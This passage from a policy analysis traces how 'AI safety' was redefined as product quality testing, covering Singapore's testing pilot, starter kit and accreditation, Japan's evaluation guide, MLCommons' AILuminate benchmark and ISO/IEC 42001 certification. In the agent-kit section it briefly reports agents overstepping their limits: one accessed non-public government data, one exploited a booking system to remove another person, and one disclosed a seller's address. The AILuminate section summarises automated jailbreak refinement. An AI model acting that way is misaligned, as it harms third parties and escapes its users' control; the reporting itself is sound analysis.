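- **Consistency with the guidelines:** write the guidelines as rules in a computer program and check the application's recommendation against them.
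- **Consistency of the answer key:** check the experts' answers in the same way. SoftServe did not run this test during the pilot.

The program could do these comparisons itself, so SoftServe, unlike most of the pilot's testers, did not need a second language model as a judge. The exercise took the two teams around 30 hours.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, and IMDA and the Foundation had not asked for any deployer's results, so the public cannot know how often the application was right. The partners did report that in some cases the application got a fact wrong but still gave the correct recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed those errors.

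The partners also reported that extracting one fact at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But by their description, the answer key had itself been made by extracting facts one at a time, so the comparison partly tested the method against its own output. The sample was also small. Even a perfect score on 100 randomly chosen reports would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

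A wrong polyp count could delay a patient's next examination and let a cancer grow. Because that would harm the patient's health, an accuracy fault in this application is also a safety fault in the engineers' oldest sense of the word. It is harder to call an accuracy fault a safety fault in many of the pilot's other applications, which drafted emails to wealthy clients, answered bank employees' questions or rewrote computer code.

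### The starter kit

IMDA used the pilot to write a guide for businesses. In May 2025 it released a draft that covered four risks. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) presented the draft and the pilot together as efforts to "operationalise AI safety". More than 60 companies commented on the draft. The finished guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), is voluntary and adds bias as a fifth risk.

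| Risk in the kit | What a tester might do | Is it product QA? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare answers with correct ones; check that a shop's chatbot declines questions unrelated to shopping | Yes: accuracy and staying on topic |
| Bias in decision making | Change selected personal attributes and see whether the decision changes | Yes: fairness |
| Undesirable content | Try to get hateful, illegal or policy-breaking text | Partly: it runs from breaches of company policy to help with weapons |
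| Data leakage | Try to extract customer records or other sensitive information | Yes: privacy |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Enter or hide instructions meant to override the safeguards | No: this is security |

Three of the five risks are simply quality faults. IMDA justified including inaccuracy by writing that it becomes a safety risk when correct answers have "real-world implications", as in medicine and law. This is a sensible criterion, and the colonoscopy application meets it, but not every application the kit is for does. IMDA itself gives the example of a poetry generator, where a made-up fact would do little damage.

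The kit's title also changed. *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, a 2025 summary page from AI Verify Foundation, describes the draft as a kit for "safety testing", whereas the finished kit is for "safety and reliability". The added word lets a business test for inaccuracy without calling it a danger. IMDA still doesn't sort the five risks into safety and reliability, and an application that passes has achieved "baseline safety and reliability" together.

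Each organisation sets its own pass mark, preferably before testing, so that it can't change the mark to suit the results. IMDA makes an exception for severe or illegal content such as terrorism, for which it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. The kit describes Litmus, a government service with 1,600 test prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application could therefore fail 80 prompts and still pass, though a single failure on a high-stakes question would require investigation. An evaluator testing whether a frontier model would help someone make a chemical weapon could not accept a 5% failure rate, and IMDA recognises this in its exception for severe content.

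Vendors' influence is easier to trace here than in the British or American documents. The companies that IMDA thanks for feedback, case studies or practical experience include Advai, AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan, which were all testers in the pilot. According to the kit, a business can choose which risks to test either by working down from a full list or by starting from what matters most to the people affected. The Foundation's earlier report on the pilot described both methods in nearly the same words, crediting the first to projects by three testing firms (Aiquris, PwC and Parasoft) and the second to projects by three others (AIDX, Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval).

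This is good evidence that the vendors' method for choosing risks entered an official text on AI safety. But the ministry had already put application testing under "AI safety" when it launched the pilot, before the vendors had tested anything for it.

### From sandbox to accreditation

In July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation made the pilot permanent as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A company works with a specialist tester for up to three months to test an AI application, then publishes a case study or report. It does not receive regulatory approval. The scheme covers applications, not the underlying models, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. By May 2026 the pilot and sandbox together had tested 30 applications. The newer applications in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) include a chatbot for children, a hiring agent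 and another application from Changi General Hospital. Of the thirteen case studies added in 2026, only one has the word "safety" in its title.

The next step was to accredit the testers. According to EDB (2026), the government's economic development agency, the Foundation argued that capable AI testing firms were hard to find because there was no clear definition of a qualified one. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme checks a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and requires a commitment to do business in Singapore. Applying is free. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives the starter kit as an example of the guidelines assessors use to check a firm's testing services.

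IMDA announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The Foundation warns buyers that hiring an accredited tester does not guarantee that an AI system is safe.

All five firms had taken part in the pilot. Participants had asked for an accreditation scheme at the time, and Resaro's Miguel Fernandes said in the Foundation's report that it would help ensure "a common standard of assessment". The Foundation had wanted one too, and lists laying the groundwork for accreditation among the pilot's original aims. The result is rather circular, because vendors contributed to the kit, assessors use the kit to judge vendors, and the Foundation offers those it accredits a chance to "shape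 emerging standards". Standards bodies often work like this, since experts in a subject tend to sell services in it. In this case, competence in AI testing will probably come to mean competence in the kind of testing these firms already do.

On the same day, IMDA announced a second starter kit for AI agents, which can use tools and act for their users. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA had consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Testers are to check which tools an agent used, what information it saw, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

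IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited recent incidents to explain why the kit was needed. An experimental OpenAI agent had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system. Another agent, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A third gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller.

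Product QA and frontier risk are harder to separate for agents. The gym agent was a faulty product, but it also broke into a system to finish a task, which is a small version of what loss-of-control researchers worry about. A business that checks whether its booking agent respects its permissions is doing ordinary quality control, but the methods could also be useful for more capable systems.

### Resaro's quality index

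Resaro has gone further than the Foundation and argued that safety is a kind of quality. It led the writing of *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a 2026 paper published with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. The paper calls it a conceptual error to treat safety as a constraint on what a system can do, "rather than an expression of quality". On this view, a customer-service chatbot that invents information in unusual cases is simply an unreliable product.

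Resaro's AI Solutions Quality Index puts the idea into practice. For each application, testers choose around fifteen indicators, such as accuracy, security and robustness. They link each indicator to tests that a computer can run repeatedly, and grade the results from A to E instead of pass or fail. They keep the grades separate so a high grade for accuracy cannot hide a low one for robustness. The buyer decides which grades are good enough.

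A German state ministry used the index in 2026, a few weeks before an election, to decide whether to launch a chatbot that answered citizens' questions about crime statistics. Resaro tested the chatbot on twelve indicators. "Safety", one of several dimensions, covered bias, stereotypes and toxic behaviour, and Resaro assessed factual accuracy separately. In another case, Resaro tested a legal research tool and found that its answers were faithful to the sources it retrieved but it often failed to retrieve the most relevant ones. The engineers learned from this what to fix, which they might not have learned from an overall accuracy score.

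The index looks like a good way to choose which chatbot to buy. It fails as a general account of safety because an accurate answer to a question about making a chemical weapon is dangerous. Resaro's testing handles this problem better than its theory does, because its testers grade safety separately from accuracy.

The paper appeared more than a year after the ministry's announcement, so it cannot be the reason Singapore started to call application testing "AI safety". It could still have an influence later, because Resaro says the index is being prepared for standardisation at ETSI, a European standards body. That would give a vendor's definition of quality a much wider audience.

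### The safety conference behind the accreditation scheme

Although the pilot dealt with product testing, Singapore still seems concerned with frontier risk, judging by where it announced the accreditation scheme. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it on 18 May 2026 at the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a conference on global safety research. IMDA organised the conference with support from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks and was not in the American consortium. More than 100 scientists and other participants came from 13 countries, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

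The first conference, in April 2025, led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sets out research on assessing risks, developing and deploying AI, and controlling systems after deployment. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore continues efforts to align international AI governance frameworks*, a law firm's briefing, dates its publication to 8 May 2025. Three weeks later IMDA presented the findings of the pilot. IMDA was therefore convening researchers on the control of advanced AI while its subsidiary called for a shift towards reliable applications.

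At the 2026 conference, participants worked on a revised consensus to be released later that year. They planned to add a fourth area, on making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, and ways to manage the risks of agents. They also wanted stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, as these approach the abilities of the best closed models. IMDA's programme still included these frontier-risk subjects even as the testing industry grew.

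Appearing at the same conference may have given the accreditation scheme some scientific standing and the researchers a host government with a practical reason to keep inviting them. But it is weak evidence for a coalition effect, because a conference announcement shows only that the two groups were at the same event. Better evidence would be frontier research that IMDA funded because of its interest in assurance, or tests that passed from one group to the other. The agent kit comes closest, since both the safety institute and the sandbox contributed to it.

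### Japan's guide to evaluating AI safety

Japan's AI Safety Institute wrote its own broad definition of "AI safety". In September 2024, it published the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The guide covers systems that include a large language model, so it applies to finished products such as a bank's chatbot.

The institute treats AI safety as a condition with six elements: a human-centred approach, safety in the narrow sense, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. It says the risks to society include psychological and economic risks as well as physical ones. Japan AISI cites the British institute's introductory paper for this part of the guide. Under a definition this broad, the misquoted savings rate could count as a safety failure because it costs customers money.

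According to Japan AISI's summary, the guide also draws on the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business, NIST's risk framework and its supplement on generative AI, and a Singaporean catalogue of ways to evaluate language models. NIST's influence is clearest when the guide's six elements are compared with NIST's seven traits of trustworthy AI.

| Element of "AI safety" in Japan | Nearest trait of "trustworthy AI" at NIST | Is it product QA? |
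|---|---|---|
| Human-centred approach | None | No |
| Safety | Safe | Only where a fault could hurt somebody |
| Fairness | Fair | Yes |
| Privacy protection | Privacy-enhanced | Yes |
| Security | Secure and resilient | No |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | No |
| No separate element | Valid and reliable | Yes |

The two lists are very similar, but NIST uses the title "trustworthiness" and counts safety as one part of it, while Japan's institute calls the whole list "AI safety". This is horizontal creep in an official definition, and it came about when a Japanese government body gave its institute's name to a list much like NIST's. Accuracy and reliability, which are central to product QA, have no element of their own in the Japanese list, though its reference to economic risks leaves room for them.

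The institute says it prepared the guide from a survey of international publications and tools. Any testing tool reflects a decision about what to measure, so a survey of tools gives their makers, whether companies or public bodies, some indirect influence over the list. South Korea's institute went further by agreeing to develop safety standards with Scale AI.

Japan also has an older tradition of industrial quality management. AIST, a national research institute, first published a guideline on managing the quality of machine learning in 2020, four years before the safety institute's guide. The two subjects share an audience, since Kazuaki Nimura, a chief researcher at the safety institute, spoke about its evaluation guide and red-teaming at the third AI Quality Management Symposium in November 2024. But he spoke two months after the guide came out, so his talk is not evidence that quality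 managers influenced it. Policy documents from Japan, the United States and Singapore are a better-documented source of the guide's contents.

Safety and quality have since moved closer together. *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), a May 2026 announcement, describes a research project that produced guidelines for "ensuring safety and quality" in AI that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its examples are captioning pictures, diagnosing wear in infrastructure from photographs, and moderating social media. The guidelines offer one framework for both captioning and infrastructure diagnosis, although a missed crack in a bridge could kill people and a bad caption usually does little harm.

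For another part of the project, the Japanese testing vendor Citadel AI interviewed companies that build or run generative AI and agents, then organised criteria, standards and methods to help businesses put AI safety principles into practice. This is the clearest case in Japan of a vendor helping to write guidance on AI safety, but the work came 20 months after the institute settled on its six elements.

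## The MLCommons chatbot benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academic researchers, built one test for general-purpose chatbots with one scale of grades, whereas Singapore's starter kit lets each organisation choose its own pass mark. MLCommons was already known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that measure how fast computers run machine-learning software. On an early web page, *AI Safety Working Group*, it credited MLPerf with giving engineers a concrete meaning for "faster" and hoped that safety benchmarks would do the same for "safer". If they do, people who rely on the grades will take "safe" to mean whatever the test measures.

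### Who built it

*Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* (Kanter, 2023) announced the group's founding on 26 October 2023, less than a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit. It gave toxicity, misinformation and bias as examples of safety risks. The first participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip makers Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, along with academics from Stanford, Chicago and Eindhoven. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and MLCommons' president, had spent nine months assembling them, so the work began before the British or American institute existed. But government policy may have influenced the group's language, because its founding press release on Business Wire linked the benchmarks to AI developers' voluntary commitments on safety and security.

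Testing vendors also helped to write this definition of safety. Employees of Credo AI, Patronus AI and Haize Labs co-wrote the paper on the trial benchmark, and four people from PRISM Eval, a tester in Singapore's pilot, co-wrote the later paper. MLCommons also paid companies to write test questions and label answers. But AI developers and chip makers started the project. Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm provided the initial money for version 1.0, according to a mid-2024 progress update from MLCommons.

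In its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the MLCommons consortium defends itself against the charge of a conflict of interest by citing its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside suppliers. These are reasonable protections against a test that favours one developer, but they do less to stop developers from jointly leaving out a hazard that would embarrass them all.

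### The change of name

MLCommons published the trial version of its benchmark in April 2024 as the "AI Safety Benchmark v0.5". The mid-2024 update still used "AI Safety" for both the group and the benchmark. By the release of version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, the benchmark was called AILuminate and the group was called the AI Risk and Reliability working group (press release in AIwire, 2024). Both names therefore changed in the second half of 2024, before either Britain or the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

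The technical paper on AILuminate does not explain why the group changed its name. MLCommons comes closest to giving a reason in an undated post, where it calls reliability the group's "focus – and namesake" and argues that more reliable AI would "both grow markets and protect society". American politics may also have played a part, since the release came a month after the election of Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, but no evidence connects the two. MLCommons kept using the word "safety" for the benchmark itself. It praised "a standardized approach to AI safety" in the December press release, and it still promises "AI safety benchmarks" on the group's current page, MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

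### From prompt to verdict

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe the trial version in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They listed 13 hazard categories and tested seven. They wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and put them into templates, such as "How do I…?" and "Should I…?", to produce 43,090 prompts. They gave every prompt to 13 openly available models.

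LlamaGuard, a language model trained to spot unsafe text, judged the answers and flagged 4.8% of them. Three people checked a sample of 1,320 answers, half of them flagged. Only 358 of the 660 flagged answers were unsafe, as were 88 of the 660 that LlamaGuard had passed. After weighting the sample to match the full set of answers, Vidgen and colleagues put LlamaGuard's accuracy at about 86%. But the same weighting implies that it missed about five of every six unsafe answers, because it passed so many answers in total. The true share missed was probably lower, since the sample leaned towards the worst-behaved models, though LlamaGuard was still clearly a weak judge. Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use this version of the benchmark to assess any system's safety.

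Version 1.0, described by Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, works as follows:

1. Three hired suppliers write new prompts in 12 hazard categories. Half imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. The others imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and adds a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
2. MLCommons divides the prompts at random into two sets of 12,000, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. The other stays secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
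3. The chatbot answers each secret prompt once, with no follow-up questions.
4. Several language models judge whether each answer violates the written rules. MLCommons keeps their identities and the method of combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise build the same judges into a chatbot as a filter.
5. People check a small share of the verdicts.

MLCommons tuned the new judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they raise many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues reply that this effect largely cancels out because the judges are equally harsh on the systems used for comparison. But the top grade depends on a fixed limit of 0.1% rather than on a comparison, so even a perfectly safe chatbot will miss that grade if the judges wrongly flag more than one in 1,000 of its answers.

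### Working out a grade

A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides this percentage by the score of a reference system. It takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference.

Suppose the reference system gives 144 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts, a score of 1.2%, which was the reference model's overall rate in the trial version. A chatbot that gives 96 violating answers scores 0.8%. Dividing 0.8 by 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.67, and MLCommons publishes the grade "Good". With the same reference, the full scale would be:

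| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13 to 72 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 73 to 215 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 | 216 to 431 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 432 or more |

No system earned "Excellent" in the first results. According to *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, Anthropic's Claude, Google's small model Gemma and Microsoft's Phi were "Very Good", GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama were "Good", and OLMo, a research model, was "Poor". Gemma's grade shows how much the choice of reference matters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the version tested, which had 9 billion parameters and open weights, so it was eligible to be the reference. Since it was "Very Good", it must have given at most half as many violating answers as the reference.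 If MLCommons had used the better of the two small models as the reference instead of the worse, it would have at least halved the number of violations allowed for every grade below "Excellent".

The overall grade also became more lenient between the two versions. Vidgen and colleagues gave each model the lowest of its hazard grades, to avoid overstating its safety. AILuminate pools all 12,000 answers and gives each the same weight. A chatbot with ten violating answers, all to prompts about weapons of mass destruction, would therefore be "Excellent" overall. Its separate grade for weapons would be "Poor" if the reference had the same 0.3% violation rate for weapons as in the trial, because ten violations in 1,000 prompts is more than three times that rate. MLCommons publishes both grades, but it intends the overall one for people without technical knowledge who are deciding whether to buy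 or release a system, and they are the readers least likely to check the separate grades.

### What counts as a hazard

Ghosh and colleagues classify the 12 hazards as physical, nonphysical or contextual. The table instead groups them by how they relate to product quality assurance and frontier risk.

| Type | Hazard categories | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Product faults | Specialised advice without a disclaimer, sexual content, hate | 3,000 |
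| Legal liabilities | Intellectual property, defamation, privacy | 3,000 |
| Severe harms | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons | 5,000 |
| Mixed | Nonviolent crimes, from vandalism to hacking | 1,000 |

Some of these could be classified differently, since hate speech is also illegal in some countries. But only the weapons category and some of the prompts on hacking, and perhaps terrorism, are clearly about frontier risk. Most of the severe harms are crimes against one person or a few people.

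The benchmark does not cover the central task of product QA either. Under the rules on medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, and judges must not consider whether it is true. A bank's chatbot would fail for giving sound financial advice without a disclaimer, but pass if it recommended a savings account based on the wrong interest rate and told the customer to consult a professional. MLCommons also acknowledges that a system could do well by refusing to answer anything useful. AILuminate therefore measures reliability only in the sense of how consistently a chatbot avoids forbidden content.

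Ghosh and colleagues also exclude bias, environmental damage, long conversations and expert attackers. They describe bias, which had been one of Kanter's three examples of a safety risk, as a challenge for later work. According to *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, the benchmark was not meant to measure whether models deceive people or become hard to control. Vidgen and colleagues had distinguished "immediate" hazards, such as factual errors, from "future" ones, such as rogue AI agents, which they considered more speculative and harder to measure.

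The list of hazards looks most like the rules of an online platform. That is unsurprising, because Vidgen and colleagues consulted more than ten sets of community guidelines from companies' trust-and-safety teams, earlier lists of hazards, and 12 experts from civil society. MLCommons therefore defined "AI safety" in a way that leaves out both plain accuracy and loss of control. When AILuminate came out, Mattson defended the breadth of the list, saying that safety institutes could not necessarily consider every hazard in a "full featured product safety space". He was right that the institutes were not testing for defamation, but the MLCommons list omits the risks they were set up to study, so its length does not make it broader.

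### What a good grade implies

MLCommons has explained the grade "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another answer on the same page. Only the first explanation follows from the method, which uses a ratio to compare a chatbot with two small models. The ratio doesn't measure whether the chatbot's risk is tolerable in Guide 51's sense, so if every developer's models were equally bad, they would all be graded "Good".

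Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the range of error around a score can span more than one grade, and that an expert attacker would get far more violations than the benchmark finds. They report a preliminary study in which PRISM Eval used software to improve its prompts repeatedly, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. PRISM Eval sells this kind of testing, so it had a reason to look for such a result, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

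Cisco (2026) makes a similar criticism from outside, arguing that AILuminate and other popular safety benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because they allow only one question and one answer. Cisco also has a product to sell and runs a rival leaderboard, though MLCommons had already acknowledged the single-question limitation. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of the trial version had found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for AILuminate.

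MLCommons replies that a good grade means relatively low risk within the tested hazards, not an absence of risk, and that buyers should not rely on the benchmark alone. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a second benchmark, a trial one for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It measures the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. According to MLCommons' results page, three of 39 anonymous systems were rated "Very Good" for safety, but none was rated above "Good" for security. Buyers cannot use these results to choose a chatbot because the systems are not named.

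### Later versions and official use

Version 1.1 added French. In mid-2025 MLCommons (2025) released a trial in Chinese with the AI Verify Foundation, its partner since May 2024. It also announced a partnership with NASSCOM, an Indian technology trade association. Mattson said at the time that MLCommons takes its mission of making AI better for everyone to mean "growing the market" in a way that benefits everyone. A workstream on AI agents now has three leaders.

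MLCommons has since drawn up an "AI Reliability Map", which sets out the rules an AI system should follow in normal use and under attack. It lists product safety and frontier safety separately, alongside functionality, data protection and psychosocial limits. Frontier safety includes offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but not loss of control. The map separates ordinary faults from severe risks more clearly than AILuminate's overall grade does, but it puts both under "reliability", so that word now covers much of what "AI safety" used to cover.

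Governments have adopted less of this than MLCommons hoped when it named regulators as one of its main audiences. MLCommons says that neither NIST's risk framework nor its supplement on generative AI mentions AILuminate. The closest official links are the partnership with Singapore's foundation and an employee of the European Commission's AI Office who co-wrote the paper. The consortium also works on ISO's 42119 series of standards for testing AI, through which its methods may reach official texts more slowly.

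Companies quickly began using the project in their marketing. Before the benchmark existed, Intel advertised its founding membership of the AI Safety group as part of its commitment to "advancing AI responsibly". Sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first published results. MLCommons has stricter rules for advertising a grade. A company may use the MLCommons name only with results from the official test, and must describe results from retired versions as obsolete. It must also present a system as untested if anyone has changed its instructions or safeguards since the test. If the bank adds its own instructions to a model graded "Very Good", it cannot advertise its chatbot with that grade.

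## Management certificates and European product law

MLCommons grades the answers of one version of one chatbot. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, a company earns a certificate for how it manages AI, regardless of how its chatbots answer. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, treats some AI systems as products that must meet legal requirements before anyone sells them. Certification companies have an interest in both, because they sell the certificates and some hope to check products under the Act.

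### What the auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, duties and records it uses to control its AI. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI, as well as the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society.

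Joe Sigman, of the American audit firm Schellman, explained how certification works in practice (Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*):

1. In the first stage, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads the policies and documents and decides whether the organisation is ready for a full audit.
2. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches procedures in use and collects evidence that the organisation applies its controls.
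3. The organisation corrects any failures, and the certifier issues a certificate that lasts three years.
4. The auditor returns in the second and third years for a shorter review, which includes a sample of the controls. Renewal requires another full audit.

If the bank with the savings chatbot applied for a certificate, the auditor would check that the bank had considered the risk of wrong answers, put somebody in charge of that risk, and kept records of its tests. The auditor would not put 3,000 questions to the chatbot. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a bank that knowingly accepted a high rate and recorded its reasons might still pass.

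*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, also distinguishes auditing the organisation from evaluating the system. The certificate can cover just one department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. An auditor could confirm that a frontier developer has a procedure for assessing weapons risks, but would not learn whether its model can help somebody make a weapon.

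The certificate still has some value, because a company with a working procedure will test again when it changes the model and the old test result goes out of date. But the certificate is evidence only of how the company works, and certifiers have long had rules to stop clients from implying more. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, allows "no ambiguity" about what has been certified, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Clients reference to certification body*. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* forbids clients to put the mark on products. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, tells clients that its mark covers "your management system, not your products".

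### Certificates as advertising

Companies can say more about a certificate in a press release than they can with a mark. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers with a certificate, issued by Schellman. It accurately described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing risks. It also hoped to give the public "further assurance" of its "strong commitment to AI safety", and it listed testing that systems "behave as intended" among the framework's main elements. Because Anthropic is known for its research on catastrophic risks, a reader could easily think the announcement was about those risks, but the standard prescribes no test for them.

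Salesforce, a business software company, wrote that the certificate for its AI agents and other AI products "isn't just a badge" but "proof" that the company combined fast innovation with ethical guardrails. It said the certificate reaffirmed its commitment to managing AI "responsibly, safely". Salesforce also called the certificate an "accreditation", a term that properly applies to certifiers, not their clients.

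Sapia.ai, which sells AI job interviews, came closer to making a claim about the product itself. Its chief executive said in *Sapia.ai Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Responsible AI Management* (2025) that certification formalised the company's long-standing practice of building AI that was "safe for people decisions".

None of the three companies claimed that an auditor had found its models safe. They applied the word "safety" to their commitments, management or established practice, and left readers to connect it with the certificate. In these cases the certifiers' customers stretched the meaning of "safety", although the certifiers' own rules discouraged this.

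### Who checks the certifiers

In July 2025 BSI, Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors and "radically different levels of assessment", and noted that qualified auditors are scarce (BSI, 2025). It was launching ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for companies that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001. Its subjects include conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the time an audit should take, clients' use of marks, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (ISO, 2025). The German standards body DIN published a draft of the European version in August 2026 (DIN, 2026).

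BSI had a commercial reason for its warning, because it sells certification and competes with the unchecked providers. But the problem was real. Sigman recalled that one organisation had claimed to be the first with a certificate before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was out.

*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, cautions that ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, although people sometimes assume it applies to all AI auditing. The standard does not cover testing a bank's chatbot for jailbreaks, for example.

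Accreditation bodies enforce such rules by watching a certifier carry out an audit and reviewing its procedures. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, said seven certifiers were close to finishing this process, including BSI, Schellman and Intertek, which sells performance testing as "Safe AI". Another twelve had applied. UKAS said the programme supported the British government's plan for an assurance profession.

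BSI became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 that November, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), and it also held Dutch accreditation. Schellman already had American accreditation when it certified Anthropic, so BSI was not the first accredited certifier worldwide. BSI was also seeking to become a notified body, one of the outside organisations that can assess products under the AI Act.

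In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a scheme for firms that test AI. It assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its findings (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Firms must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (trying to break into a client's systems) or apply for it at the same time. Buyers previously had no independent way to tell whether a tester understood AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

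The CREST scheme deals more directly with the technology than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because testers must examine the whole system: the model, its instructions, data and tools, and whatever its answers affect. The scheme accredits only the tester, whereas AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, certifies products. CREST calls its subject security and does not claim to cover safety in general.

### High-risk AI as a product

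Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and the courts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) gives an estimate that 10% to 15% of all AI systems are high-risk. The bank's savings chatbot would not normally be one of them, but software that scores loan applicants would.

The rules follow a pattern that the EU has used for product safety since 1985:

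1. The law sets essential requirements in broad terms. A high-risk system needs risk management, suitable data, transparency, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
2. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the technical detail. In May 2023 it gave ten subjects to two of them, CEN and CENELEC.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the "harmonised standards".
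4. The Commission publishes a reference to each standard it accepts. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence otherwise.
5. For most high-risk systems, the company does the assessment itself and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and medical devices.

The standards are voluntary, but companies have strong reasons to follow them. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the draft Act alone does not tell a provider what to do. It also argued that, under the liability rules then proposed, people suing over a product that met the standards would find it much harder to prove a defect.

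An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, not a harmonised one. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. It contrasts the standard with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that assessors can use to examine an application step by step.

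A closer match is EN 18286, which BSI published in Britain in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems, and is meant to give them the presumption of conformity (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). Providers would have to document how they test, manage risk and build in human oversight.

Product quality assurance is therefore part of European AI law, although the Act does not simply call it "safety". The Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights as things to protect, and makes accuracy a separate requirement. Guide 51 separates quality from safety in a similar way. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the first safety institutes, and borrowed its structure from older product law. Testing vendors did not need to redefine AI safety to get accuracy into the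 Act.

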